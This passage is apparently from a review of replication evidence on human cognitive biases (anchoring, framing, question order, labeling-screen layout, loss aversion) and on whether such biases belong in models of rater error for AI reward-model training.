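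Many Labs 1 varied the participants but kept the materials fixed, which Monin and Oppenheimer regard as a serious gap. They made this criticism even though the project had just confirmed one of their own findings. In that experiment, people imagine entering a casino and seeing a man roll three dice. If all three come up six, they guess that he has been rolling for longer than if he gets two sixes and a three. The result was significant in 30 of the 36 samples.

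Monin and Oppenheimer accept that people react this way to those two rolls. But no laboratory tried three threes, or replaced the dice with a lottery or a horse race, so the replication cannot show that the effect is general. By their count, nine of the other 12 studies also relied on a single vignette (a short imaginary scenario) or a single set of materials. They put more trust in their own earlier experiment, which tested 16 situations in one laboratory. The effect was missing from some situations but present overall.

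Klein and colleagues, who ran the replications, largely agreed. They replied that they had tested "just a single operationalization" of each idea, meaning one concrete way of putting it into practice, and that their data could not be used to judge others. They defended direct replication as one step in a longer process in which researchers state in advance which details should not matter, run the experiment, and revise the theory if the effect disappears.

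Schwarz and Strack argued that even identical materials may not create the same experiment. Many Labs 1 had reused the answer options from a 1983 German survey question about television, although viewing habits had changed. In this case, though, the effect was almost exactly as large as in the original study. Kahneman wrote that the wording of instructions, and even the font, can affect behavior, and he wanted original authors to comment on every replication plan before data collection. Many Labs 2 came close to this by consulting them.

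If Kahneman is right that some effects depend on such details, those effects could be real and still be a poor basis for modeling raters, who work through very varied prompts in interfaces that weren't designed to produce the effects. Monin and Oppenheimer's objection is also more serious for AI training than for most psychology, because a reward model learns from thousands of different comparisons, and a bias has to appear across many kinds of material to shift its scores in general.

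### Three tests for a bias in raters

A bias should pass three tests before it goes into a model of rater error, and these tests apply to each family of biases below.

A finding survives only if the effect exists, and the best evidence for that is a preregistered multi-lab replication with a significant effect in the original direction. A null result from such a replication should outweigh many older positive papers, because publication bias could have produced those papers without any real effect. If there is no multi-lab replication, the next best evidence is a single large direct replication.

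The effect also has to be large enough to matter, judged by the replication's estimate, since the original is probably inflated. There is no universal cutoff. Averaging doesn't remove even a small systematic error, so a bias with a d of 0.15 could matter if it affects every comparison in the same direction, but probably won't if it affects only a few unusual prompts.

Finally, the effect has to appear when people judge AI output. A replication with casino stories or disease scenarios makes this more plausible but cannot establish it. Establishing it requires an experiment in which people score or compare AI answers and the researcher varies the supposed cause of the bias.

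## Does anchoring hold up?

Anchoring is one of the most reliable effects in psychology when people consider a number and then give one of their own. A number that is merely in view has little or no effect, and experiments with numbers flashed too briefly to notice have failed to replicate. Most alignment papers that cite anchoring use the term for something else, such as the influence of earlier items or of a first impression.

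### Estimates that follow a given number

Jacowitz and Kahneman set the usual procedure for testing anchoring in 1995, with 156 students and 15 questions. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* gives the example of a question about the length of the Mississippi River. Some students first said whether it was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and others did the same for 2,000 miles. When they then estimated the length, the median was 300 miles in the first group and 1,500 in the second. Students who saw no number gave a median of 800.

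In Many Labs 1, Klein and colleagues repeated four of the questions with more than 5,000 people. The anchoring effect was significant for every question in all 36 samples, and each effect size (d) was larger than the original study's 0.93.

| Question | Average estimate after a low number | Average estimate after a high number | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 3,200 (told "more than 100") | 26,700 (told "fewer than 50,000") | 2.42 |
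| Height of Mount Everest, in feet | 11,800 (told "more than 2,000") | 34,500 (told "less than 45,500") | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 1.03 million (told "more than 200,000") | 3.00 million (told "fewer than 5 million") | 1.79 |
| Distance from San Francisco to New York, in miles | 2,850 (told "more than 1,500") | 3,990 (told "less than 6,000") | 1.17 |

A change in procedure may explain part of the increase. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people whether the true figure was above or below the anchor, but Many Labs 1 told them which it was. Knowing a true bound rules out some wild guesses, so answers spread less, which raises d even if the gap between the two groups stays the same. A blog post on the replication, *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, reports that the gaps were smaller than in 1995 on all four questions, although it appears to compare averages with the original medians.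 Klein and colleagues also note that the 0.93 comes from correlations averaged over all 15 questions, in a study with a different design. The larger d's are therefore poor evidence that anchoring is stronger than Jacowitz and Kahneman thought.

Later work makes it less likely that the true bounds strengthened the anchoring effect. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, varied the procedure and found that such directional information made little or no difference. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, lists directional information among the features associated with weaker anchoring. Across 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors, the meta-analysis puts the overall effect at 0.825, on a scale almost identical to d. The effect remains large after correction for publication bias. An effect of 0.825 means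 that a random person who saw the high number gives a higher estimate than a random person who saw the low number about 72% of the time. It is a better general guide to the size of anchoring effects than the 2.42 for births.

### How much of the effect is a mistake?

Suppose someone thinks Everest could be any height up to 60,000 feet, with all heights equally likely. Their best guess is 30,000 feet. Learning the mountain is higher than 2,000 feet rules out the bottom of the range and raises their best guess to 31,000. Learning it is lower than 45,500 feet reduces their best guess to 22,750. So if people had used the bounds only as facts, the group with the low number would have guessed higher than the group with the high number. The same holds for other starting beliefs, because ruling out low values can never reduce an average.

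Since the estimates went the other way, people must have been responding to the choice of number. Someone who says that a mountain is higher than 2,000 feet is usually talking about a mountain not much higher than that. The blog post therefore defends the participants, arguing that they treated the number as a hint from someone who knew the answer, and that doing so would have improved their estimates if the anchors had been closer to the truth. The effect was also largest for births per day, about which most people know very little, and smallest for the distance across the country, as we would expect if people sensibly combine a hint with what they already know. The metastudy likewise found weaker anchoring when people felt they knew more about the subject and when the number was less informative.

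A number that people know to be random is a better test, because nobody should treat it as a hint. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy a bottle of wine and five other products at a price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. Students with higher digits then offered more, and a 2010 replication found much the same. But two later studies set the price by rolling dice and found no effect. One of them, *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020), used the random price in an offer to buy a bottle of wine from participants. Both dice studies involved selling and the earlier ones buying, so we can't be sure that the dice made the difference.

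Other evidence on prices points to a smaller effect than the early papers reported. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found a moderate effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a replication of another experiment by Ariely and his coauthors, in which people said how much they wanted to be paid to listen to unpleasant sounds. The replication found an effect about half as large as the original.

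One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people take the number as a hint. In a similar study by Chapman and Johnson using Social Security numbers, about a third of participants said they thought the numbers were informative, but the link between number and estimate was only a quarter as strong in this group as among the other participants. Some of the effect therefore looks like error, though nobody has established how much.

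If a company's guidelines set 7 out of 10 as the score for a typical answer, raters who stay close to 7 are following instructions. Correcting their ratings as if the 7 were an arbitrary anchor would remove guidance the company intended.

### Numbers in the background

An incidental anchor is a number that people see but never have to think about. In a 2008 experiment by Critcher and Gilovich, people gave higher sales estimates for a new phone when it was called the P97 than when it was called the P17 (d = 0.30). FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online catalog of replications, records that the effect fell to d = 0.04 in Many Labs 2, which was not significantly different from zero.

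Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, ran three more studies with the same basic method. They found clear evidence of ordinary anchoring but no significant incidental anchoring. According to FORRT's *Seemingly incidental anchoring*, they concluded that people have to think explicitly about a number before it anchors them.

One meta-analysis of the published literature put the effect of incidental anchoring at 0.40 even after correcting for publication bias, ten times the Many Labs 2 estimate. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reanalyzed almost the same studies, using only the test that each paper based its claim on, and found a corrected effect close to zero. About 73% of the published tests were significant, but an estimated 6% of all such tests would be, compared with 5% by chance alone.

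The strongest exception in that literature came from auctions of 1,477 classic cars, where the price of one car had a small effect on bids for the next (d of about 0.2). But bidders had probably paid attention to the previous price, which gave them information about the market.

A 2006 study reported that subliminal anchors, numbers shown too briefly to notice, affected price estimates when people were in a hurry. In 2021, Röseler and colleagues published two preregistered replications and found no such effect.

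A labeling screen shows many incidental numbers, including item codes, timers and payment amounts. On this evidence, a model of rater error can leave them out unless raters have a reason to use them.

### Do people stop adjusting too soon?

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation for anchoring was that people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too early. Epley and Gilovich later described this insufficient adjustment as a loop:

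1. The person checks whether the anchor itself is a plausible answer.
2. If it isn't, the person moves some distance away from it.
3. The person checks whether the new value is plausible.
4. If it is, the person stops and reports it. Otherwise, the person moves again.

When a range of values seems plausible, people adjusting from an anchor stop at the nearest edge of that range. Someone who would accept any height for Everest between 15,000 and 40,000 feet will answer near 15,000 if they start from 2,000, and near 40,000 if they start from 45,500.

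Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned the loop into a formula:

adjustment after t seconds = (jumps completed by then) × (length of a jump)

The person adjusts away from the anchor in a fixed number of jumps, then stops. Suppose someone starts at an anchor of 2,000 feet and makes five jumps of 3,000 feet, one per second. The estimate is 11,000 feet after three seconds and 17,000 after five, so people who have less time should end up closer to the anchor.

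The researchers tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 people. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was half or double the true length. Estimates were about 1,570 kilometers longer after the high hints than after the low ones, a very large effect. A time limit halved the typical duration of the task but did not significantly increase anchoring. In another study, 368 people answered three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, some with only seven seconds for each. Anchoring was again strong, and the time limit made no difference. The other two studies also found no effect of time, and the average correlation between time pressure and anchoring across all four was 0.02.

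The researchers conclude that the current version of the theory is wrong. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify how long a jump takes, so a defender could claim that people finish adjusting almost instantly. They suggest that people may adjust back and forth instead of in one direction.

Evidence is mixed on whether mental load strengthens anchoring. The metastudy found stronger anchoring when people had to keep something else in mind, which fits the idea that adjusting away from an anchor takes effort. Röseler (2024) reports three replications with 657 people in which neither this load nor a warning about anchoring had an effect.

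In the main rival theory, selective accessibility, an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it. Someone asked about a very high mountain would think of snow and thin air, and guess high. This would make anchoring a kind of priming, but the theory has fared badly too. Röseler and colleagues regard it as already falsified, and the metastudy's results also fit it poorly. In a third theory, scale distortion, the anchor changes how large the numbers on the response scale seem but not the underlying belief. If this is correct, anchoring would alter scores but not choices.

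### Scores and two-way choices

Two of the four studies by Röseler and colleagues are especially relevant to raters because people did not type a number. In one, 290 people estimated the distance between two cities by clicking on a line that ran from 0 to 1,300 kilometers and was marked with the anchor. The anchoring effect reversed, with estimates falling by about 56 kilometers for every 100 added to the anchor. Other researchers have also seen answers shift away from a value marked on a visual scale, but a follow-up study on the type of scale was inconclusive. A developer who put a suggested value on a rating slider could not safely predict which way it would shift the scores.

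The remaining study used a two-way choice, like a preference comparison. Sixty people saw a grid of b's and d's for two seconds and then chose between two counts of the b's, the correct one and one closer to a hint. With 40 b's on the screen, for example, the hint could be "more than 15" and the choices 30 and 40. The hint had no significant effect, and the researchers reported no evidence of anchoring in this format.

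That conclusion is less secure than it looks. The study planned for 100 people, and its main test of the hint covers only the trials without a time limit. The published coefficients imply that people in those trials chose correctly about 59% of the time without a hint and 57% with one. When people had one second to answer, the figures were about 64% and 55%. Averaged over both conditions, the hint reduced accuracy by about six percentage points, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance would rarely produce such a difference. I would treat this as tentative evidence of a small effect, and would not cite the study as proof that two-way choices are immune to anchoring.

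Most preference comparisons lack the ingredients of numeric anchoring anyway. The rater reads two answers and picks one, usually without considering a number or estimating a quantity. Scoring is more exposed, since it asks for a number, and the interface may supply another one, such as an example score or an earlier rater's verdict. (A score from an AI raises the further question of how far the rater trusts the machine.)

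We can work out when such an anchor would do harm by using a simple model, in which a person's answer is a weighted average of their own judgment and the anchor:

score = (1 − w) × own judgment + w × anchor

Here w is the weight on the anchor. Suppose a rater thinks one answer deserves 80 and another 60, and w is 0.25. If the screen shows 50 next to both, the scores become 72.5 and 57.5. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the better answer still scores higher. If the screen instead shows 40 next to the better answer and 80 next to the worse one, the scores become 70 and 65. With these anchors, the worse answer would score higher if w were above one third.

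A reward model learns mainly from differences between answers, and an anchor that is the same for every answer mostly shrinks those differences. Anchors that vary between answers are more dangerous because they can change the ranking. Hiding earlier scores from raters would remove the most obvious source of varying anchors without requiring an estimate of w.

### Are some raters easier to anchor than others?

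Correcting each rater's scores with a separate w, estimated from a few test questions, requires people who are strongly anchored on one question to be strongly anchored on others. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, tested this with data from 41 studies and 9,825 people. They calculated susceptibility in four ways, including the distance between a person's estimate and the anchor. The average correlation between people's susceptibility scores on two questions was only 0.13, so one score accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

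Averaging over more questions should in principle make the scores more reliable. With a correlation of 0.13, a test would need about 16 questions to reach a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler gave 78 people 18 questions on topics as different as the weight of a polar bear and the number of moon landings. The reliability of all four scores was still very low or zero.

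Participants showed anchoring on 14 of the 17 questions analyzed, even though they had been told about the effect and asked to resist it. The study had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have reduced anchoring somewhat, but a line in the rater guidelines won't eliminate it.

A few of the 41 studies produced consistent scores, but mostly for reasons other than susceptibility to anchoring. If every anchor in a study is high, a person who always guesses high will look easy to anchor. Röseler and colleagues found that people with high susceptibility scores in these studies had often just given larger estimates in general. In the study with the highest correlation, 0.93, participants priced three hotels at once with the same anchor.

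Anchoring can be strong on average without susceptibility to it being a stable trait of each rater. Anchors may affect everyone about equally, or a person's susceptibility may change from one question to the next. In either case, a separate w for each rater would mostly capture noise, and so would a screening test meant to remove raters who are easy to anchor. A single w for everyone doing the same task is more defensible, provided it is measured on that task.

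### Anchoring in rating tasks

In 2020, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh made one of the few direct attempts to test anchoring in ratings of conversational systems, in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*. They assigned 77 raters to different conditions to judge the systems' output, and concluded that anchoring may have made the ratings more consistent. Developers often take agreement among raters as a sign of good data, but raters who all lean towards the same number will agree more whether or not they are right. The sample was small, the systems were much weaker than chatbots in 2026, and greater consistency does not show how far an anchor moved the scores.

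There is more evidence from legal decisions, where people also have to choose numbers by judgment. Setting compensation is a better parallel to scoring an answer than guessing a mountain's height, because neither compensation nor a score can be looked up. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 29 studies, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues found an effect of 0.58 in the experiments that included a group without an anchor. It is therefore plausible that a suggested number would also shift scores for AI answers. To confirm this, researchers would need to show raters the same answers with randomly chosen numbers beside them, and such experiments still seem to be rare.

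None of this evidence shows whether raters are swayed by whatever they read first, even if it contains no number. Testing that requires experiments that vary the order of the answers.

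## Do framing, wording and question order change ratings?

An elicitation effect is a change in people's answers caused by the wording, scale or order of the questions. Several of these effects replicate well. The most famous, the framing effect, replicated at about half its original size, while two related effects were slightly reversed. Elicitation effects also appear in rating tasks, where changing only the layout of a labeling screen has shifted the share of texts that raters call hateful or offensive by about seven percentage points. Researchers have done much less testing of these effects on comparisons of AI answers.

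### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group read that Program A would save 200 people, and that Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first program, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

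The two descriptions are equivalent, and both programs save 200 people on average. But most people chose the certain program when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Researchers often attribute this switch to loss aversion, although the experiment shows only that the switch happens.

In Many Labs 1, Klein and colleagues repeated the problem with 6,271 people and found an effect (d) of 0.60, compared with 1.13 originally. If the two programs are equally popular overall, a d of 1.13 means that about 75% of one group and 25% of the other choose the program with the certain outcome. With a d of 0.60, the figures are about 64% and 36%. The effect was significant in 31 of the 36 samples, and its size varied between sites no more than chance would predict.

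A second framing problem from the same 1981 paper replicated less well. People imagine buying two items, one for $15 and one for $125, and learn that another branch of the store, 20 minutes away, sells one of them for $5 less. In the original study, 68% would make the trip when the discount was on the cheap item and 29% when it was on the expensive one, although the saving is the same. Klein and colleagues updated the prices and products for Many Labs 2 and found 49% and 32% (d = 0.40, compared with 1.08 originally). Framing therefore affected choices in two quite different scenarios, but the effects reported in the 1981 paper were at least about twice as large as those in the replications.

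### Changing a word or two

Survey researchers studied wording long before psychologists wrote about framing. In 1941, Rugg reported that 62% of Americans answered "no" when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% answered "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, mention the same contrast in questions about cigarette advertising. They add that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones, which is a concern for ratings of tone or helpfulness.

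Many Labs 1 reports a d of 1.96 for the difference between asking whether to "allow" speech and asking whether to "forbid" it, against 0.65 for the original study. The 0.65 is actually the logarithm of the odds ratio, which still has to be converted to d. Rugg's percentages give a d of about 0.36. If answers split evenly overall, a d of 1.96 would mean a gap of about 70 percentage points between the two groups, compared with 16 in Rugg's study. The article gives no percentages for the replication. If most participants favored free speech, comparing "yes" answers to the two questions would produce a very large gap even without a wording effect, because people with that view would say yes to "allow" and no to "forbid". The result also varied a lot between sites. It is reasonable to believe that the wording affects answers, but not that the effect is this large.

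A different change of wording had a large effect in Many Labs 2. Participants saw an object and two groups of objects. The object shared one defining feature, such as the length of a flower's stem, with every member of the first group and had a looser overall resemblance to the second. Participants matched the object by the defining feature 64% of the time when asked which group it "belongs to", but 44% of the time when asked which group it was "most similar to" (d = 0.86).

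By contrast, whether people were asked to choose an option or reject one made little difference in replication. In a 1993 experiment by Shafir, people imagined serving on a jury in a custody case. One parent was average in every respect, and the other had stronger good points and stronger bad points. Shafir proposed that people look for merits when they choose and faults when they reject, so the second parent should attract both kinds of verdict. In his experiment, 64% of those awarding custody picked this parent, and so did 55% of those denying it. These figures total 119%, but they would total 100% if rejecting were simply the reverse of choosing. Among the 7,901 people in Many Labs 2, the figures were 45.5% and 47.6%, which total about 93%, a slight effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.13, compared with 0.35 originally).

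### Answer options and earlier questions

The answer options also affect what people report. In the television experiment from the 1980s, which Many Labs 1 repeated, one group chose from categories running from "up to half an hour" a day to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's lowest category was "up to two and a half hours". Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours when that was the top category. The replication found a d of 0.49. The usual explanation is that people assume the middle of the scale describes a typical person and estimate their own viewing relative to it.

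Earlier questions can also change answers, but less reliably. In a 1950 survey, Americans were more willing to admit reporters from communist countries if they had first been asked whether those countries should admit American reporters. Presumably, after asking for fair treatment, they felt they should offer it. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment, usually with North Korea as the other country, and found an effect of d = 0.30, compared with 0.16 in the original.

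A later experiment on question order did not replicate. Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The two answers correlated at 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when it came second, as if the first question had put the relationship in people's minds. In Many Labs 2, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.44 respectively, a small difference in the opposite direction. Among participants who answered these questions at the start of the session, as in the original study, the correlation was 0.41 in either order.

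Both Many Labs projects also shuffled the order of their experiments for each participant. In Many Labs 1, no effect depended on its position in the session, and in Many Labs 2, position made very little difference. A question can influence answers to the next one when the two are closely related, as with the questions about reporters, but people don't seem to carry much over from one unrelated task to another.

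### One item or two

In the less-is-better effect, people value the cheaper of two gifts more highly when each person sees only one. In a 1998 experiment by Hsee, participants imagined a friend giving them a goodbye present. One group imagined a $45 scarf from a store where scarves cost $5 to $50, and the other a $55 coat from a store where coats cost $50 to $500. The scarf group rated the friend as more generous. Many Labs 2 repeated this with adjusted prices and 7,646 people, who rated the scarf-giver's generosity at 5.50 and the coat-giver's at 4.61 on a scale from 0 to 6. The effect was slightly larger than Hsee's (d = 0.78, compared with 0.69).

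Someone who sees only one gift can judge it only against others of its kind, and the scarf was expensive for a scarf while the coat was cheap for a coat. People who see both gifts can compare the prices directly, so the effect should disappear. Many Labs 2 did not test whether it does.

A rater who scores answers one at a time is in a similar position. The rater may give a polished two-line reply a 9 because it is excellent for a short reply, and a thorough report with a weak ending a 7 because it falls short of what a report could be. The same rater might prefer the report when comparing the two side by side as replies to the same request. Ghafouri and colleagues mention a related result from 1971, in which people chose one option over another but rated the second higher. Comparisons derived from single scores may therefore differ from the choices the same raters would have made between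 pairs. The risk is greatest when developers pool scores from different kinds of request, since raters judge each kind by a different standard.

### When a different answer is reasonable

A changed answer is a mistake only if the two questions mean the same thing, and participants can often argue that they don't. Forbidding a speech suggests punishing the speaker, while not allowing it may suggest only withholding permission. "Belongs to" and "is similar to" are different relations. In the television survey, people who don't know exactly how much they watch can reasonably assume that the researchers built the scale around normal viewing. Hsee asked participants about generosity, and spending near the top of the range for scarves may well be more generous than spending near the bottom of the range for coats.

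This reply could apply even to the disease problem. Suppose a reader takes "will save 200 people" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The certain program may then be better than stated in the first version and worse than stated in the second, so it makes sense to choose it in the first and avoid it in the second. Adding "exactly" would test this reading. People's choices in the discount problem are harder to defend, because the trip takes 20 minutes and saves $5 in both versions.

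How a developer should respond to a wording effect depends on whether the two wordings ask the same question. If they do, and the answers differ, at least one set of ratings contains systematic error. If they ask different questions, there is nothing to correct, and the developer has to decide which question the AI should learn from. Kern and colleagues leave both possibilities open for their own results. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish variation that comes from weighing real considerations differently, which can be worth learning, from variation that follows surface wording or presentation order, which is not. Their consistency checks are one way to look for the second kind.

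### Matching the effects to a rating screen

People who design rating tasks have to make most of the choices that these experiments varied. The table pairs each effect with the most similar design choice. The pairings are analogies, since nobody in the Many Labs projects judged AI output.

| What the experiment varied | Original d | Replication d | Nearest choice in a rating task |
|---|---|---|---|
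| Lives saved or lives lost | 1.13 | 0.60 | Asking which answer is "more helpful" or which is "less harmful" |
| Allow or forbid | 0.65 | 1.96 (size doubtful) | Asking whether an answer is acceptable or whether to block it |
| "Belongs to" or "similar to" | Varied by culture | 0.86 | The words that name the criterion |
| Choosing or rejecting | 0.35 | −0.13 | Picking the better answer or discarding the worse one |
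| Low or high answer categories | 0.50 | 0.49 | The range and labels of a scale |
| Which reporter question came first | 0.16 | 0.30 | The order of related criteria for one answer |
| Relationship or whole life first | 0.48* | −0.07* | Scoring specific qualities before or after overall quality |
| $5 off a cheap or an expensive item | 1.08 | 0.40 | Judging the same improvement in a short or a long answer |
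| A good scarf or a cheap coat, seen alone | 0.69 | 0.78 | Single scores or pairs |
| Which of two countries came first | 0.48 | 0.01 | Placing an answer on the left or the right |

*These two figures are differences between correlations (Cohen's q), not d.

Asking which reply is "more helpful" rather than "less harmful" changes the quality being judged as well as the frame. A refusal may be both less harmful and less helpful than the other reply, so raters should sometimes choose differently under the two questions. A purer test of framing would compare asking which answer has more correct statements with asking which has fewer incorrect ones, when both answers contain the same number of statements.

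A change in ratings does not always affect the reward model. As with anchors, a strict-sounding scale that lowers every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The damage is greater when raters give yes-or-no labels, because the shift changes which borderline texts count as harmful, and when the wording changes partway through a project. For example, if a company rewrites its scale in the month when raters start to see answers from a new model, and the new scale leads to higher scores, the new model will look better than it is.

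Placement is the easiest of these problems to handle. In the last row of the table, people rated how similar two countries were, such as the United States and Mexico, and the order of the countries made no difference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites older evidence that position can matter. Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings, and people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason.

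Even a strong preference for one side does little harm if the software assigns sides at random. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 units of reward, and raters act as if the answer on the right were worth an extra 0.8. In the Boltzmann-rational model with β at 1, raters pick A about 79% of the time when it is on the right and 43% of the time when it is on the left. With random placement, the average is about 61%, close to the 62% expected with no side preference. If B always appeared on the right, raters would pick it more often than A.

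### Experiments on labeling screens

The best direct evidence on screen design comes from Kern and colleagues, who randomly assigned 917 raters in the United States to one of five versions of a labeling task. All raters read the same definitions and labeled up to 50 tweets, from a set of 3,000, for hate speech and offensive language. The versions differed only in how the two questions were arranged.

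| Arrangement | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

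The highest and lowest figures differ by 6.7 percentage points for hate speech and 7.4 for offensive language. Since annotators were randomly assigned to versions, the layout is the likely cause. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single-screen layout, which gave the lowest figures for both labels, is also the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

They describe an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) that makes these effects look hard to predict. Raters called 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions shared a screen, and about 34% or 35% when the questions were on separate screens. Putting the questions together thus raised the share of offensive labels in 2022 but lowered it a year later. Question order had a more consistent effect. In both studies, raters found more hate speech when the hate speech question came first, though the difference was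 7.3 points in the first study and less than two in the second. A developer who used the 2022 results to correct the later labels would have overcorrected for order and adjusted for layout in the wrong direction.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on the labels from each version. These were small text classifiers, not reward models. For offensive language, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%, with the single-screen model lowest. That model's predictions also differed most from those of the other four. The layout therefore affected the models, but they did no better on labels from their own version than on labels from the others.

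The order of the items may matter as well as the order of the questions. Beck (2025) reports in *Improving Annotation Quality* that raters became slightly less likely to label a text hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. Draws and colleagues' example of the paella pans suggested that raters may also judge an item by contrast with the ones just before it. One rater described this in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), a project in which people scored how subjective texts were. After several highly subjective texts in a row, this rater felt more alert to objectivity and gave the next ones lower scores than they might otherwise have received. The project did not test this impression. Giving each rater a separate random order would stop such contrasts from favoring the same texts every time.

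### Changing the question in a preference comparison

Hate-speech labels are yes-or-no judgments. For preference comparisons, the closest experiment is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), which treats question wording as a way to get people to choose by whatever rule the training algorithm assumes.

Participants learned the scoring of a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, collects coins and tries to reach a goal. They then compared short stretches of its route. Under one rule, people prefer the stretch that earns more points, and under the other, they prefer the stretch whose decisions sacrifice less of the best achievable final score. The two rules can lead to different choices, for example when one path collects a coin but wastes time and the other heads straight for the goal.

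Nine people were asked a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" Another nine were asked to choose the path with "better immediate outcomes", and a third nine the path that "reflects better decision-making". The "immediate outcomes" wording moved choices slightly but significantly towards the points rule. The "decision-making" wording moved them slightly towards the decisions rule, but not significantly. In a follow-up with ten people per group, the vehicle could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place. Neither new wording had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one significantly shifted choices towards a rule the researchers had not intended.

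Wu cites this work as showing that simple changes in wording or display shift raters' preferences in RLHF. That is true of display. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed about 40 people in each group the relevant totals beside each path, their choices moved clearly towards the matching rule. The evidence on wording is much weaker, because it comes from a few dozen people comparing paths in a game, and the significance tests count individual choices, so the habits of one or two participants could strongly affect the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that most chatbot training treats an answer as a single step, where their rules largely coincide.

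Raters' beliefs about the AI can also change their choices. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants compared videos of a simulated self-driving car, and the researchers altered what some of them believed about its abilities. This significantly changed their preferences. The change need not be an error, because a risky maneuver may be sensible only if the car can complete it. But raters with different beliefs about the AI's abilities may be answering different questions without knowing it.

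Wu's own experiment used real AI answers and suggests that many preferences between them are weakly held. Fifty raters each compared 20 pairs. For four of these, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one the rater had chosen, and asked why they had chosen it. Raters did not object in 91% of cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it without noticing the swap. The experiment does not show that a different question would have changed anyone's choice, because the swap came after the choice. Still, a rater who will defend either answer is probably easily swayed by changes in wording.

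Explicit training had a stronger effect than rewording in the grid game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten people to calculate each rule and had them practice it with feedback, and their choices moved clearly towards whichever rule they had learned. When people applied the training to a new game, only the points rule carried over. Those who had learned the harder rule reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect it had tired them.

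## Does loss aversion hold up as a model of raters?

Prospect theory, the account of risky choice that made loss aversion famous, replicates well, but loss aversion is in more doubt. Estimates of the weight people give a loss range from the same as an equal gain to about twice as much, depending on the stakes and the method of measurement. Most of these estimates come from gambles over money, and a rater comparing two chatbot answers usually doesn't stand to win or lose money on either. The best-known training method based on prospect theory gives losses no extra weight by default.

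### Prospect theory in one gamble

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is often what they already have. A value function then converts the gain or loss into a subjective value. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the form that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α, if z is at or above z₀

v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α, if z is below z₀

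Here z is the outcome and z₀ the reference point. The exponent α, typically 0.88, makes each extra dollar matter a little less than the one before. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, multiplies losses only. If λ is 1, a loss weighs as much as an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of λ was 2.25.

The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are higher than the actual probabilities for rare events. This could explain why someone would choose a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 over a sure gain of 5, and would also accept a sure loss of 5 to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000.

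Suppose a coin toss wins you $150 or loses you $100. With α at 0.88, the gain has a value of 82.2 and the loss 57.5, before multiplying the loss by λ. We can leave out the decision weights, since the two outcomes are equally likely. With λ at 2.25, the bet is worth 0.5 × 82.2 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 57.5, or about −23.6, so you decline it. With λ at 1.31, the average in one meta-analysis, it is worth about +3.4, so you accept. The choice switches at a λ of about 1.43, well within the range researchers debate.

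### A replication that could not measure loss aversion

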